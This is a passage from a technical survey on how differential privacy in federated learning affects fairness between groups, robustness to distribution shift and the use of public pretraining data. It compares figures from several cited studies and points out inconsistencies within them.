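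The small extra gap with eight clients probably doesn't mean uneven data protect anybody. The ordinary model already had a combined gap of 0.428, and the private one was so poor that it must have missed many people of every skin tone. If a detector finds only 30% of the group it serves best, its equal opportunity gap cannot exceed 30 percentage points. The same effect, when more extreme, gives useless models narrow gaps. The disparate impact ratio has no such limit, because halving every group's rate leaves the ratio unchanged, but the paper does not report the two measures separately for the uneven splits.

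The experiment has one clear strength, which is that Wasif and colleagues tuned every method separately for even and uneven data. Badly chosen settings are therefore a less likely explanation than in the early centralised studies. A weakness is that the uneven split may have changed more than the placement of the photographs. Four or eight independently drawn mixes need not average out to the mix in the whole collection, so some skin tones may have become rarer in the pooled training data. That would be a test shift as well as client heterogeneity. (The researchers also tested the detectors in simulated fog and rain, which is a test shift of another kind.)

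Two other methods in the experiment had narrower gaps on uneven data. PUFFLE, which combines private training with a penalty for unfairness, had a combined gap of 0.365 with four clients, against 0.487 for plain private training, but its precision fell further, to 0.273. The researchers' own method, RESFL, had a gap of 0.239 and a precision of 0.538, both better than ordinary training. RESFL discourages the model from encoding skin tone and gives more weight to clients whose models are about equally certain for every group. It offers no differential privacy guarantee, so its results don't show that a private model could do as well.

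### Narrower gaps under stricter privacy

Wasif and colleagues also varied the privacy budget with four clients.

| ε | Precision, even split | Combined gap, even split | Precision, uneven split | Combined gap, uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.638 | 0.226 | 0.484 | 0.389 |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.362 | 0.384 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 0.461 | 0.341 | 0.326 | 0.487 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.329 | 0.271 | 0.458 |

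Going from no privacy to ε = 2 widened the gap sharply, but making privacy stricter still narrowed it. This may be because moderate noise mainly makes the detector miss people who are hard to detect, while heavier noise makes it miss the easy ones too. The gaps at ε = 1 and ε = 0.5 were both much wider than the gap without privacy, so comparing only those two models could wrongly suggest that stronger privacy is fairer.

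The privacy penalty in the combined gap was smaller with uneven data than with even data at all three budgets (0.122 against 0.136 at ε = 2, and 0.069 against 0.103 at ε = 0.5). The share of precision lost was about the same at ε = 2 (20% for even data and 21% for uneven), but at ε = 0.5 it was 38% for even data and 44% for uneven. If uneven data do worsen the privacy penalty, they may do so mainly when the noise is heavy.

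In two further experiments with evenly split data, privacy slightly narrowed the combined gap but greatly reduced accuracy, and neither result is an improvement in fairness. On the Adult census data, the gap went from 0.319 to 0.302 while accuracy fell from 85.3% to 70.6%, making the private model less accurate than one that always predicts a low income. The paper gives the protected attribute as gender in one place and race in another. On TweetEval, a collection of tweets labelled by sentiment, the gap went from 0.044 to 0.042, a change smaller than the variation between runs. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 37.2%, which is little better than guessing among the three labels.

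### Noise compared with encryption

Some researchers suggest that organisations with uneven data should protect their updates with encryption instead of noise. Wasif and colleagues' *Empirical Analysis* of client fairness, mentioned earlier, compared differential privacy with two cryptographic methods. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. In secure multi-party computation, each client splits its update into random-looking shares and sends them to different parties, so that no party can read the update alone. Either method should produce almost the same sum as ordinary training. An encrypted run is therefore about as fair as a run without privacy noise, so comparing it with a differentially private run comes close to measuring the privacy penalty.

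Wasif and colleagues concluded that encryption gives more equitable results than differential privacy when data are uneven across clients. But their accuracy figures do not show that uneven data hurt the differentially private models more. The table gives the accuracy lost when client data change from even to uneven, for handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images.

| Protection | Points lost on digits | Points lost on clothing |
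|---|---|---|
| Noise added by each client | 6.2 | 13.5 |
| Noise added by the server | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 6.7 | 25.7 |
| Secure multi-party computation | 6.7 | 25.2 |

Uneven data reduced accuracy less with noise than with encryption, partly because a noisy model's accuracy can already be low. With server noise, accuracy on clothing was only 33% even when the clients had similar data.

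The study's main fairness measure is loss disparity, the variance of the clients' losses. According to the study's text, disparity falls as ε rises, as mentioned earlier, but its tables show the opposite for three of the four cases below. For evenly split digits, for example, the text describes a change from 0.00657 to 0.01260 as a reduction. The tables are more reliable, so the figures here come from them. They are for q-FedAvg, a version of federated averaging that gives more weight to clients with high losses, with each client adding its own noise in the private runs.

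| Data | Split | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Even | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Digits | Uneven | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.091 |
| Clothing | Even | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Clothing | Uneven | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.034 | 0.003 |

On digits, noise made the clients' losses more equal than encryption did, and more noise made them more equal still. This may only be because the model served every client about equally badly. The results on clothing images better support the claim that uneven data makes the privacy penalty worse. Noise had little effect on disparity when clients had similar data, but when their data differed, it made disparity 5 to 13 times as large as under encryption.

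These results are weak evidence in either direction. The disparity for encrypted training on unevenly split brain scans is about 0.00015 in one table and 0.0456 in another, in what appears to be the same setting. The researchers also chose the training settings on a model without privacy and reused them for the private models, which can exaggerate the penalty. Their algorithm sets the standard deviation of each round's noise to the sensitivity divided by ε. This omits a factor that depends on δ in the usual formula for Gaussian noise, so their ε values are not comparable with those in other studies.

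### What encryption leaves exposed

Even if encryption were fairer, it would not replace differential privacy. Encryption keeps the server from reading a client's update, but it doesn't limit what people can infer from the finished model. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis with an average confidence of 95% for patients in its training data and 80% for other patients. Encrypting the updates changes neither figure. Anyone who can query the model can still treat an unusually confident answer as a sign that the patient was in the training data, and so attended one of the hospitals. Differential privacy limits how much any such test can reveal.

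The membership attacks in the *Empirical Analysis* also scored higher when data was uneven across clients. On evenly split digits, the attack score was 0.21 at ε = 2, 0.33 at ε = 8 and about 0.62 under homomorphic encryption. With an uneven split, the scores were 0.33, 0.48 and about 0.74. The exact values are doubtful because Wasif and colleagues define the score as half the average difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 0.5, yet both scores under homomorphic encryption do.

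The *RESFL* paper describes encryption and differential privacy as complementary, and engineers often combine them, for example by adding noise to secure aggregation. A group of hospitals could avoid the privacy penalty and its unequal losses by using encryption alone, but it would give up protection against attacks on the model. The *Empirical Analysis* estimates that it would also need two to three times as much computation.

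### A separate clipping bound for each client

Du and colleagues kept the noise but changed the clipping. The server chooses a separate bound for each client in every round, so that clients with high losses can keep more of their updates. Raising one client's bound can harm the others, because the noise must be large enough to hide the largest update that any client may send. If one client's bound rises from 1 to 3 and all the others stay at 1, the noise triples for everyone. The server therefore looks for bounds that limit both the average loss and the largest difference between one client's loss and the average.

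The tests used data that were already uneven across clients. The clients were simulated data holders, vehicle sensors or accounts on the social network X, and in the two image datasets each client held only one class. The table compares the new method with private federated averaging that uses the same bound for all clients. It gives the variance of accuracy across clients in squared percentage points.

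| Data | Clients | Mean accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served tenth | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100 | 75.8% → 78.5% | 10.8% → 15.5% | 845 → 735 |
| Vehicle sensors | 23 | 83.3% → 74.5% | 43.2% → 42.4% | 249 → 170 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,101 | 59.9% → 50.0% | 15.7% → 9.5% | 616 → 537 |
| Clothing | 10 | 62.1% → 60.6% | 28.5% → 32.2% | 311 → 241 |
| Small colour photographs | 10 | 50.3% → 49.9% | 42.0% → 43.2% | 23 → 17 |

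The variance in accuracy across clients fell by 13% to 32%. On the synthetic data and the two image datasets, the worst-served clients gained accuracy. On the sensor and tweet data, accuracy became more even only because both the best-served and worst-served clients lost accuracy and the best-served lost more. The worst-served tenth of X accounts lost six points. Lower variance across clients is therefore no more reliable a sign of fairness than a narrower gap between groups.

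Giving badly served clients more weight before clipping can also fail. Private q-FedAvg does this by enlarging their updates, but a common clipping bound can remove the enlargement. Its variance was higher than that of plain private averaging on the synthetic data (1,290 against 845) and the tweets (730 against 616), but lower on the clothing data (201 against 311).

Du and colleagues report that, on unevenly distributed data, adding differential privacy made accuracy less even across clients with both ordinary averaging and q-FedAvg. They did not repeat the comparison on evenly distributed data, so their results don't show whether the unevenness made the penalty worse. The privacy guarantee is also uncertain. They give a noise multiplier of 1 but no ε, and with only 10 or 23 clients, a client-level guarantee is likely to be weak. The server also sets the noise according to the largest bound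 in the round, and it calculates the bounds from the clients' updates. Removing one client could therefore change both the amount of noise and the other clients' bounds, which the proof does not seem to account for.

### Separate models for similar clients

If the problem is that clients with different data must share a model, the server could group similar clients into clusters and train a model for each cluster. Malekmohammadi, Taik and Farnadi tested this with an example-level privacy guarantee in *Differentially Private Clustered Federated Learning* (2024). They divided 21 clients into one cluster of three and three clusters of six. In most of their tests, each cluster's images were rotated differently, so a digit that was upright for one cluster was sideways or upside down for another.

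They judged fairness by whether privacy reduced every client's accuracy by the same amount. They measured each client's loss in accuracy against a model trained without privacy on all the data in its cluster, then took the largest difference in loss between any two clients. Under this definition, a fall from 98% to 90% for one client and from 85% to 77% for another is perfectly fair, even though their accuracies remain 13 points apart. Besides the effect of privacy, the measure includes the accuracy a client loses when the server puts it in the wrong cluster.

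Noise makes such mistakes more likely. Existing methods often let each client choose the model that gives it the lowest loss, which works badly at the start of training. In an example adapted from Malekmohammadi and colleagues, two clients need a parameter near −5.5 and two need one near 5.5, and the server starts its two models at −13 and 0. All four clients choose the model at 0, where their updates cancel out, so neither model ever changes. The alternative is to group clients with similar updates, but privacy noise can hide the similarity.

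They make the first round much less noisy by having each client use all its data as one batch. A client with N examples and batches of size b takes N/b steps in one pass over its data, and the noise in each step has variance proportional to 1/b². The noise in the whole update therefore has variance proportional to 1/b³, if the noise multiplier stays the same. The server then groups the first-round updates. Later rounds use small batches, and once the models have improved, clients choose between them by loss.

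At ε = 5 on images of digits and clothing, the method performed about as well as one that knew the true clusters. At every privacy budget tested on these data, it was more accurate for the smallest cluster than two other clustering methods, and in most of the experiments it had the smallest difference in accuracy between that cluster and the rest. However, the clusters were unusually clear, since real clients seldom differ as sharply as upright and upside-down images.

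Clustering also gives small clusters noisier models. When each client adds its own noise, averaging over n clients divides the noise by √n, so the model for the cluster of three has about 2.6 times as much noise as a single model for all 21 clients would. Under client-level privacy with a trusted server, the noise grows even faster as the cluster shrinks. *Differentially Private Federated Clustering with Random Rebalancing* (2025) reduces this noise by moving randomly chosen clients into clusters that are too small. Adding this step to an existing clustering method raised accuracy at various values of ε. A larger minimum cluster size reduces the noise further but puts more clients in the wrong cluster. Clients with rare kinds of data therefore get either a noisier model or one trained partly on data unlike their own.

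## Whether privacy costs more accuracy when test conditions change

A hospital that joins a federation after training ends gets a model trained on other hospitals' patients, which will probably be less accurate there whether or not the training was private. Such a shift increases the accuracy penalty from privacy only if the private model loses more accuracy than a non-private one. In theory, the penalty can grow or shrink, depending on how the inputs change. In a federated experiment with simulated driving, a private model lost a larger share of its accuracy than a non-private one in cloud and moderate fog, but not in rain.

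### How a shift changes the cost of noise

Consider a linear model that predicts a number y from an input x as θᵀx, with half the squared error as its loss. Suppose private training adds noise ξ to the parameters, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. If the ordinary model's error on a test example is r = θᵀx − y, the private model's loss on that example is

½ (r + ξᵀx)² = ½ r² + r · ξᵀx + ½ (ξᵀx)²

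Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because ξ has mean zero and does not depend on the test example. The last term becomes ½ xᵀΣx. Averaging over the test examples then gives

extra test loss = ½ tr(M Σ)

where M, the second-moment matrix, is the average of xxᵀ over the test inputs. This is the noise term in Tran and colleagues' formula for a group's extra loss, but for squared loss it is exact.

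The ordinary error r does not appear in the result. Suppose a new treatment makes the same symptoms less dangerous, so that outcomes change but inputs stay the same. Both models then make larger errors, but the noise adds the same amount of error as before. That amount changes only if the inputs change.

Suppose a model has two uncorrelated features, and the noise added to each parameter has variance 0.01. In training, both features have mean zero, and their variances are 1 and 0.01.

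| Test data | Second moment of feature 1 | Second moment of feature 2 | Extra loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Feature 2 varies more | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Feature 2 is 2 units higher for everyone | 1 | 4.01 | 0.025 |
| Feature 1 varies less | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The second row could describe a blood measurement that is nearly the same in all the adults used for training but varies widely among children. The third could describe a laboratory whose machine gives higher readings. In the last row, where the new patients resemble one another more than the training patients did, noise reduces accuracy only about a quarter as much.

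A demographic group is also a shifted test distribution, because its members' inputs have their own second-moment matrix. Suppose feature 2 has a variance of 0.01 in group A and 1 in group B, and noise adds 0.005 to the error for A and 0.010 for B. If B makes up 10% of the people in the training data but half of those who later use the model, the average added error rises from 0.0055 to 0.0075, although it stays the same within each group. A larger average added error under a shift may therefore reflect a gap between groups that already existed.

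### Noise builds up where training data vary little

The table assumes equal noise on every parameter, as in output perturbation. DP-SGD adds noise at every step instead, and later steps partly correct it. The correction is weak for a feature that hardly varies in training, because the training loss barely depends on that feature's parameter.

Let λ be a feature's second moment in training and η the learning rate. If every step uses all the data and no gradient is long enough to clip, each step multiplies the parameter's existing error by 1 − ηλ and adds new noise with variance η²σ². After T steps, the variance of the accumulated noise is

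η²σ² · (1 − (1 − ηλ)^(2T)) / (1 − (1 − ηλ)²)

With η = 0.1 and 100 steps, this variance is 17 times as large for the feature with λ = 0.01 as for the one with λ = 1. If it is still 0.01 for the first parameter (λ = 1), it is about 0.172 for the second (λ = 0.01). The extra loss from noise is then 0.006 in training conditions and 0.091 when the second feature's variance rises to 1. The shift therefore multiplies the extra loss by about 16, compared with 2 in the table.

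Client heterogeneity in training could reduce this problem, even if it causes others. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size train together, and feature 2 has a variance of 1 at one of them and 0.01 at the other nine. Its second moment in the pooled data is then 0.109, and the noise variance on its parameter falls from 0.172 to 0.078. At a new hospital where the feature has a variance of 1, noise would add 0.044 to the loss instead of 0.091.

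But adding unusual cases to the training data doesn't always help. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* presents a theoretical analysis in which more atypical training examples do not improve test accuracy under DP-SGD. This is compatible with the hospital result because the unusual hospital supplies a tenth of all the data, and all its patients inform the same parameter. If rare cases are each unusual in a different way, few examples inform any one parameter, and noise can hide what they have in common.

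### Clipping can help or harm under a shift

The bias from clipping behaves differently under a shift. If clipping changes the parameters by b, it adds

g_test · b + ½ bᵀ M b

to the test loss, where g_test is the gradient of the ordinary model's test loss. On the training data, this gradient is zero at the best-fitting model, so clipping can only raise the loss. Under a shift, the ordinary model is no longer the best one, and clipping may move the parameters towards the new best model or away from it.

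Suppose a model has one feature with a second moment of 1, and its coefficient is 2 after ordinary training and 1.5 after clipping. Under training conditions, clipping raises the loss by 0.125. At test, clipping reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.125 if the best coefficient is 1, but raises it from 0.5 to 1.125 if the best coefficient is 3.

Private training can help in this way when it prevents a model from learning a misleading cue. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's private model, for example, did not learn the rarer of the emojis that marked a tweet's sentiment. On tweets without emojis, a model that had relied on them would lose its accuracy advantage, because its accuracy would fall more than the private model's.

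### Why accuracy can behave differently from loss

A private model's accuracy may fall furthest below a non-private model's in moderately difficult conditions. Suppose a classifier is right whenever an example's score is above zero, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that privacy noise adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. A shift that makes examples harder lowers the average score.

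| Average score | Ordinary accuracy | Private accuracy | Privacy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 98.3% | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 97.7% | 92.1% | 5.6 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 76.0% | 8.1 |
| 0.2 | 57.9% | 55.6% | 2.3 |

Privacy reduces accuracy only slightly when the task is easy, because most examples have scores too high for noise to change the answer. The loss is also small when the task is nearly impossible, because even a model trained without privacy is hardly better than guessing. A moderate shift may therefore increase the loss for a very accurate model and reduce it for one that was already inaccurate, even though the noise is the same.

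### Detecting people in cloud, rain and fog

In *RESFL*, Wasif and colleagues measured both models under changed test conditions. They took person detectors trained on FACET photographs split evenly among four clients and tuned each one on 6,000 clear-sky frames from CARLA, a driving simulator. They then tested each detector on 7,800 other CARLA frames, which covered clear weather and four strengths each of cloud, rain and fog. Each of these 13 conditions had 600 frames, spread evenly over three towns and ten skin tones, so changes in who appeared cannot explain differences between conditions.

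The table compares ordinary federated averaging with the private version at ε = 1. Precision is again mean average precision, and the last two columns give the share of its clear-weather precision that each model lost.

| Weather | Ordinary precision | Private precision | Ordinary loss | Private loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.395 | 0.264 | | |
| Cloud, 75% | 0.366 | 0.210 | 7% | 20% |
| Cloud, 100% | 0.339 | 0.178 | 14% | 32% |
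| Rain, 100% | 0.312 | 0.219 | 19% | 17% |
| Fog, 50% | 0.316 | 0.195 | 20% | 26% |
| Fog, 75% | 0.130 | 0.085 | 67% | 68% |

Cloud hurt the private model much more than the ordinary one, half-strength fog hurt it somewhat more, and heavy rain hurt both about equally. The rain comparison depends slightly on the baseline, because the paper's rain results list the ordinary model's clear-weather precision as 0.385 instead of 0.395. With a baseline of 0.395, the ordinary model's precision falls by 21% in rain.

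The absolute difference between the models is less worrying. Privacy reduced precision by 0.131 in clear weather, 0.160 in full cloud, 0.094 in full rain and 0.121 in half-strength fog, so the gap grew only in cloud. The private model's relative loss in fog was larger mainly because it started with lower precision. Which comparison matters more depends on the use. A car maker that needs a minimum precision would care about the private model's own precision, which was lower in dense fog than in any other condition in the table.

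The most striking figure, the private model's precision in full cloud, is uncertain because the paper's text gives 0.22 and its table gives 0.178. If 0.22 is correct, the model's precision fell 17% from its clear-weather level, close to the ordinary model's 14%. The results for 75% cloud support the table, since the private model's precision had already fallen to 0.210 there and is unlikely to have recovered in thicker cloud.

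The private model had wider fairness gaps than the ordinary model on both measures in every condition. The first measure is the disparate impact ratio's distance from 1. Arrows show the change from the ordinary model to the private one.

| Weather | Disparate impact, distance from 1 | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.236 → 0.366 | 0.245 → 0.390 |
| Cloud, 100% | 0.259 → 0.402 | 0.260 → 0.404 |
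| Rain, 100% | 0.258 → 0.383 | 0.270 → 0.407 |
| Fog, 50% | 0.265 → 0.402 | 0.287 → 0.462 |
| Fog, 100% | 0.520 → 0.696 | 0.536 → 0.739 |

Bad weather widened the gaps for both models, but the privacy penalty stayed mostly the same. Privacy added 0.145 to the equal opportunity gap in clear weather, 0.144 in full cloud and 0.137 in full rain. It added 0.175 in half-strength fog, but with only three training runs per model, this increase could be due to chance. For disparate impact, the penalty stayed between 0.125 and 0.144 in these four conditions.

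The gaps in full fog mean little because neither detector was usable there. Precision was 0.0001 for the ordinary model and rounded to 0.0000 for the private one. The ordinary model's equal opportunity gap of 0.536 also implies that it found more than half of the people in at least one group, which at that precision would require thousands of false alarms for every person found.

Results for other methods weaken the case that clipping and noise caused plain private training's losses in cloud. PUFFLE, which also adds privacy noise, lost only 11% of its precision in full cloud, while FairFed, which reweights clients for fairness and adds no noise, lost 24%. In half-strength fog, PUFFLE lost 21%, about the same as ordinary averaging.

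The clear-weather tuning also used no privacy noise, because the simulated frames contain no real people. This stage may have repaired some of the damage from private training, but only in ways the model could learn from clear frames. A detector tuned privately might do worse in clear weather too, and could then lose a smaller share of its precision in cloud. The experiment therefore cannot show how weather would affect a system trained with privacy throughout.

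### Hospital records across years

Test conditions can change even when a model stays in one hospital, because the hospital's patients, treatments and computer systems change. Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, using 21,877 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. They trained models on past years and tested them on later ones. Most yearly changes in the data were small, but the hospital's move to a new records system after 2008 caused a much larger one.

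They predicted whether a patient would die in intensive care, stay more than three days or need drugs to raise blood pressure (vasopressors). For each task, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network at three levels of privacy. The table gives AUC averaged over the later test years, so every figure reflects some distribution shift.

| Prediction | Model | No privacy | Very weak privacy (ε above 100,000) | Strong privacy | ε for strong privacy |
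|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Logistic regression | 82% | 76% | 60% | 3.54 |
| Death | Neural network | 79% | 59% | 53% | 2.65 |
| Long stay | Logistic regression | 69% | 66% | 60% | 3.54 |
| Long stay | Neural network | 67% | 63% | 61% | 2.65 |
| Vasopressors | Logistic regression | 90% | 87% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Vasopressors | Neural network | 88% | 86% | 68% | 0.66 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues expected privacy might make models more robust, because earlier theory suggested it should help on examples from a different distribution. They found no correlation between the level of privacy and robustness to the yearly shifts, except when predicting deaths, where the strongly private model seemed more robust in 2009, just after the change of system.

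That exception is weak evidence for a benefit. The private logistic regression had an AUC of 60%, so it could lose only 10 points before its rankings became no better than chance, whereas the ordinary one could lose 32. A poor model may seem robust, as it may seem fair, because its performance is already close to chance.

The lack of any correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks because the private models performed poorly, which Suriyakumar and colleagues say partly explains their result. Their private chest X-ray model had an AUC of 49% at ε = 0.84, compared with 84% without privacy, despite pretraining on everyday photographs. Berrada and colleagues later trained far more accurate X-ray models under similar privacy, so better private training could change the robustness result too.

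Suriyakumar and colleagues did find that, under strong privacy, the records of Black patients lost much of their helpful influence on predictions for other Black patients. They measured this with influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a training record were given more or less weight. Standard fairness measures showed no significant widening of the gaps between groups, probably because the models had come to predict poorly for everyone. But if a larger share of a hospital's future patients are Black, a model that learned little from the records of past Black patients may perform badly.

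### What stability guarantees

There is a better-founded argument that privacy helps on new data. A private model can't depend heavily on having seen any one example. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, turned this into a guarantee about every measurable aspect of a model's behaviour. Let φ be any measurement between 0 and 1, such as whether the model classifies an example correctly. Averaged over random training sets and training runs, φ satisfies

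|average of φ on training examples − average of φ on new examples| ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

To see why, suppose we replace a training example z with a new person's record and train again. z is then an unseen example for the second model. The two training sets differ in only one record, so differential privacy limits how much the two models' results on z can differ, on average.

With δ close to zero, the limit is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 at ε = 1 and 76 at ε = 2. At ε = 8 it is above 99.9, which rules out almost nothing. These limits are loose, but no tighter bound can be derived from ε and δ alone. In experiments on celebrity photographs, the difference between training and test accuracy for the worst-off group was smaller with stronger privacy.

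The theorem requires new examples to come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it does not cover a general test shift. It also concerns how closely accuracy on new data matches training accuracy, not how high either is. A private model that is right 60% of the time on both training data and new people satisfies it perfectly. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) gives an example in which private networks fitted the training data much less closely than ordinary ones but had similar test errors. More noise raised the error on both training and new data.

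The theorem can still help with a shift that developers know about in advance, because the measurement φ may include a change to the input, such as added fog. A developer can add fog to the training photographs, measure the model's accuracy on them and expect similar accuracy on new photographs with the same fog. This lets the developer find out whether the model does badly in fog before anyone uses it.

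The argument also works with clients in place of records. If a guarantee protects everything each client holds and the clients are a random sample of some population, the model's average performance on new clients from that population must be close to its performance on the training clients. Here ε must cover replacing one whole client with another. This could be useful for phones, but it offers little to a handful of hospitals, because client-level privacy with so few clients requires heavy noise. It also offers no guarantee for a new hospital unlike those in the population sampled.

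### Changes in the mix of groups

Developers can often foresee one common shift, a change in how many people belong to each group. The usual remedy is importance sampling, which selects examples from under-represented groups more often during training. It often fails in large networks trained without differential privacy. These networks can fit almost every training example anyway, so selecting some more often changes their predictions on new data very little. Private training prevents this close fit, which may allow importance sampling to work.

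Kulynych and colleagues compared accuracy for the worst-off group, which largely determines overall accuracy if that group makes up most of the test population. The first two methods in the table used an ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large parameters. The third added clipping and noise to importance sampling, and the fourth added noise without clipping.

| Data | Ordinary training | Importance sampling | With differential privacy | With noise only |
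|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 73.0% | 82.4% | 86.0% | 84.9% |
| Photographs of faces | 86.3% | 85.8% | 82.5% | 85.5% |
| Wildlife photographs | 41.8% | 70.6% | 51.4% | 71.0% |
| Online comments | 57.4% | 64.3% | 70.4% | 71.9% |
| Pairs of sentences | 67.9% | 70.4% | 72.3% | 70.8% |

Private importance sampling beat the version with the ℓ2 penalty on three of the five datasets. It did much worse on the wildlife dataset, probably because its smallest group is very small. Members of that group enter the batches so often that each one needs more protection.

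The gains probably come from noise acting as regularisation. Adding noise without clipping, which gives no privacy guarantee, did better than the private method on three datasets and only slightly worse on the other two. A developer who wants robustness but doesn't need privacy can therefore get most of the benefit without all the drawbacks of private training. The results also show that a change in the mix of groups doesn't necessarily harm a private model more than a non-private one.

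### Deliberate changes to the input

Privacy may do more harm when an attacker chooses the shift to cause mistakes. An adversarial example is an input with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a model give the wrong answer. Xu and Chen derived an upper limit on the loss from such changes in a small image network, and part of that limit grows with the accumulated privacy noise. Noise makes the model's parameters respond to meaningless patterns in an image. This may have little effect on ordinary images, but an attacker can add exactly those patterns.

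They tested digit classifiers at ε = 3 after adding a border to each image and shrinking it back to its original size, which makes the digit smaller. With a border ratio of 50%, accuracy was 95% on ordinary images and 50% on adversarial ones. At 75%, the figures were 86% and 1%. Accuracy on ordinary images can therefore hide great fragility, but the comparison includes no models trained without privacy, so it can't show how much of the fragility comes from privacy.

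Noise helped in a different experiment by Kulynych and colleagues. They used adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, on small colour photographs. Without noise, accuracy on such examples was about 30 percentage points higher for training images than for new ones. Noise reduced the difference to less than 10 points. A small amount also improved accuracy on the new images, but larger amounts lowered it. The amount that improved accuracy was far too small to be assumed to protect privacy, and these runs did not clip gradients, so the experiment does not show that a real privacy guarantee protects against attacks.

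### When public data differ from private data

A test shift is a difference between the private training data and the test data, not between the public pretraining data and the private data. If a hospital pretrains a network on web photographs, fine-tunes it on its own scans and tests it on more of its own scans, the pretraining data differ greatly from the scans, but the private training data and test data match. Good results in the studies below therefore do not show that a model will work at another hospital.

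Public pretraining helps private models far more than ordinary ones. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which models turned tables of facts into sentences. The outputs were scored with BLEU, which measures how closely generated text matches human text on a scale from 0 to 100. Pretraining raised the ordinary model's score from 65.7 to 69.5 and the private model's score, at ε = 8, from 24.3 to 63.2.

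They explain this by dividing training into two phases. The loss of a neural network has many valleys, some deeper than others, and training first enters one and then moves towards its lowest point. Early on, the gradient towards a good valley may be small, so noise can easily send the model into a poor one. Public data can guide the model into a good valley even if they differ from the private data. The private data are then needed to find the right point within it.

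Ganesh and colleagues tested the idea by giving a private image classifier a fixed number of training passes with little or no noise. These passes used public images similar to the private ones, public images from a different distribution, or the private images with less noise. In all three cases, the passes worked best at the start of training, even when the public images came from a different distribution.

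*On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (Thaker, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested much larger differences. It started with a network pretrained on two billion captioned web images and applied it to tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes and to two collections of satellite images. Only 0.03% of the pretraining images came from satellites or similar sensors. The table gives accuracy without privacy, starting with the pretrained network before any training on the new data.

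| Task | Pretrained only | Trained from scratch | Last layer trained | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour or no tumour | 51.2% | 78.2% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Satellite images, 62 classes | 1.6% | 19.7% | 42.1% | 58.2% |
| Satellite images, 45 classes | 56.3% | 41.9% | 91.7% | 93.6% |

On the first two tasks, the pretrained network's accuracy was no better than chance, but its features were still useful for private training at every ε tested, from 0.3 to 5. Private training from scratch reached about 10% accuracy on the satellite images at small ε, and starting from the public features improved accuracy by up to 67%. The best private approach was to train only the last layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

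Comparing the same method with and without privacy can understate how much accuracy is lost. On the 62-class satellite task, training only the last layer privately came close to the 42.1% accuracy that this method reached without privacy. But without privacy, a developer could fine-tune the whole network and reach 58.2%. Most of the accuracy lost to privacy on this task comes from having to use a simpler method.

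Thaker and colleagues explain the benefit with a linear model in which public and private tasks depend on the same few combinations of features. The private task may weight these combinations entirely differently, so public data alone cannot solve it, but private training only has to learn the weights. If 20 combinations replace 512 features of equal size, and each parameter has the same noise, the noise increases the loss by about a 26th as much, according to the formula ½ tr(MΣ). The public features help less if the private task depends on something they leave out, so a group whose illness has signs that web images never show could gain less than others.

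Xu and Chen are more pessimistic. They proved an upper limit on the loss of a privately fine-tuned network, and one term in it grows as the features in the public and private data diverge. If the features diverge far enough, the limit allows pretraining to do worse than starting from random weights. To test this, Xu and Chen pretrained networks on upright images, then fine-tuned and tested them on rotated ones.

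| Rotation | Digits | Photographs, small network | Photographs, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 70% | 91% |
| 22.5° | 97% | 59% | 66% |
| 45° | 94% | 51% | 43% |
| 67.5° | 94% | 49% | 37% |

The larger network was much better on upright photographs but worse at 45° and beyond, so a stronger pretrained model isn't always a safer choice when the private data look different. The table has no results for fine-tuning without privacy, so some of the decline may be due to the rotation alone.

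These findings need not conflict with those of Thaker and colleagues, whose network was pretrained on two billion varied images. Features learned from such a collection are more likely to include some that help with an unfamiliar task than features learned from one small set of upright photographs. Thaker and colleagues also tried a network pretrained on only 14 million images, which was less accurate than the first but still better than private training from scratch.

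Mismatched public data can also be less useful than synthetic data. *DP-KFC* (2026) rescales gradients using estimates of the loss's curvature, so that noise does less damage in the directions where the loss is most sensitive. For images of human tissue at ε = 1, ordinary private training reached 68.5% accuracy. Estimating the curvature from public images of handwritten digits raised accuracy to 73.4%, and estimating it from synthetic inputs raised it to 78.2%. Estimating it from the private images gave 78.4%, but doing so would use extra privacy budget. When the public and private images were similar, public and synthetic inputs gave almost the same accuracy, 87.6% and 87.8%.

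## Whether the gaps can be closed under the same privacy guarantee

Developers can often narrow the gaps between groups without raising ε, but no private algorithm can guarantee a gap of exactly zero and still produce a useful model. Developers can clip each group's gradients differently, add a fairness constraint to the training objective, or adjust the decisions of a finished model. All three methods require measuring how the model treats each group, and privacy noise makes that measurement least reliable for the smallest groups. The methods therefore tend to need large populations. In one experiment with a few thousand people, a fairness constraint left the model no better than guessing.

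### Why exact equality is impossible

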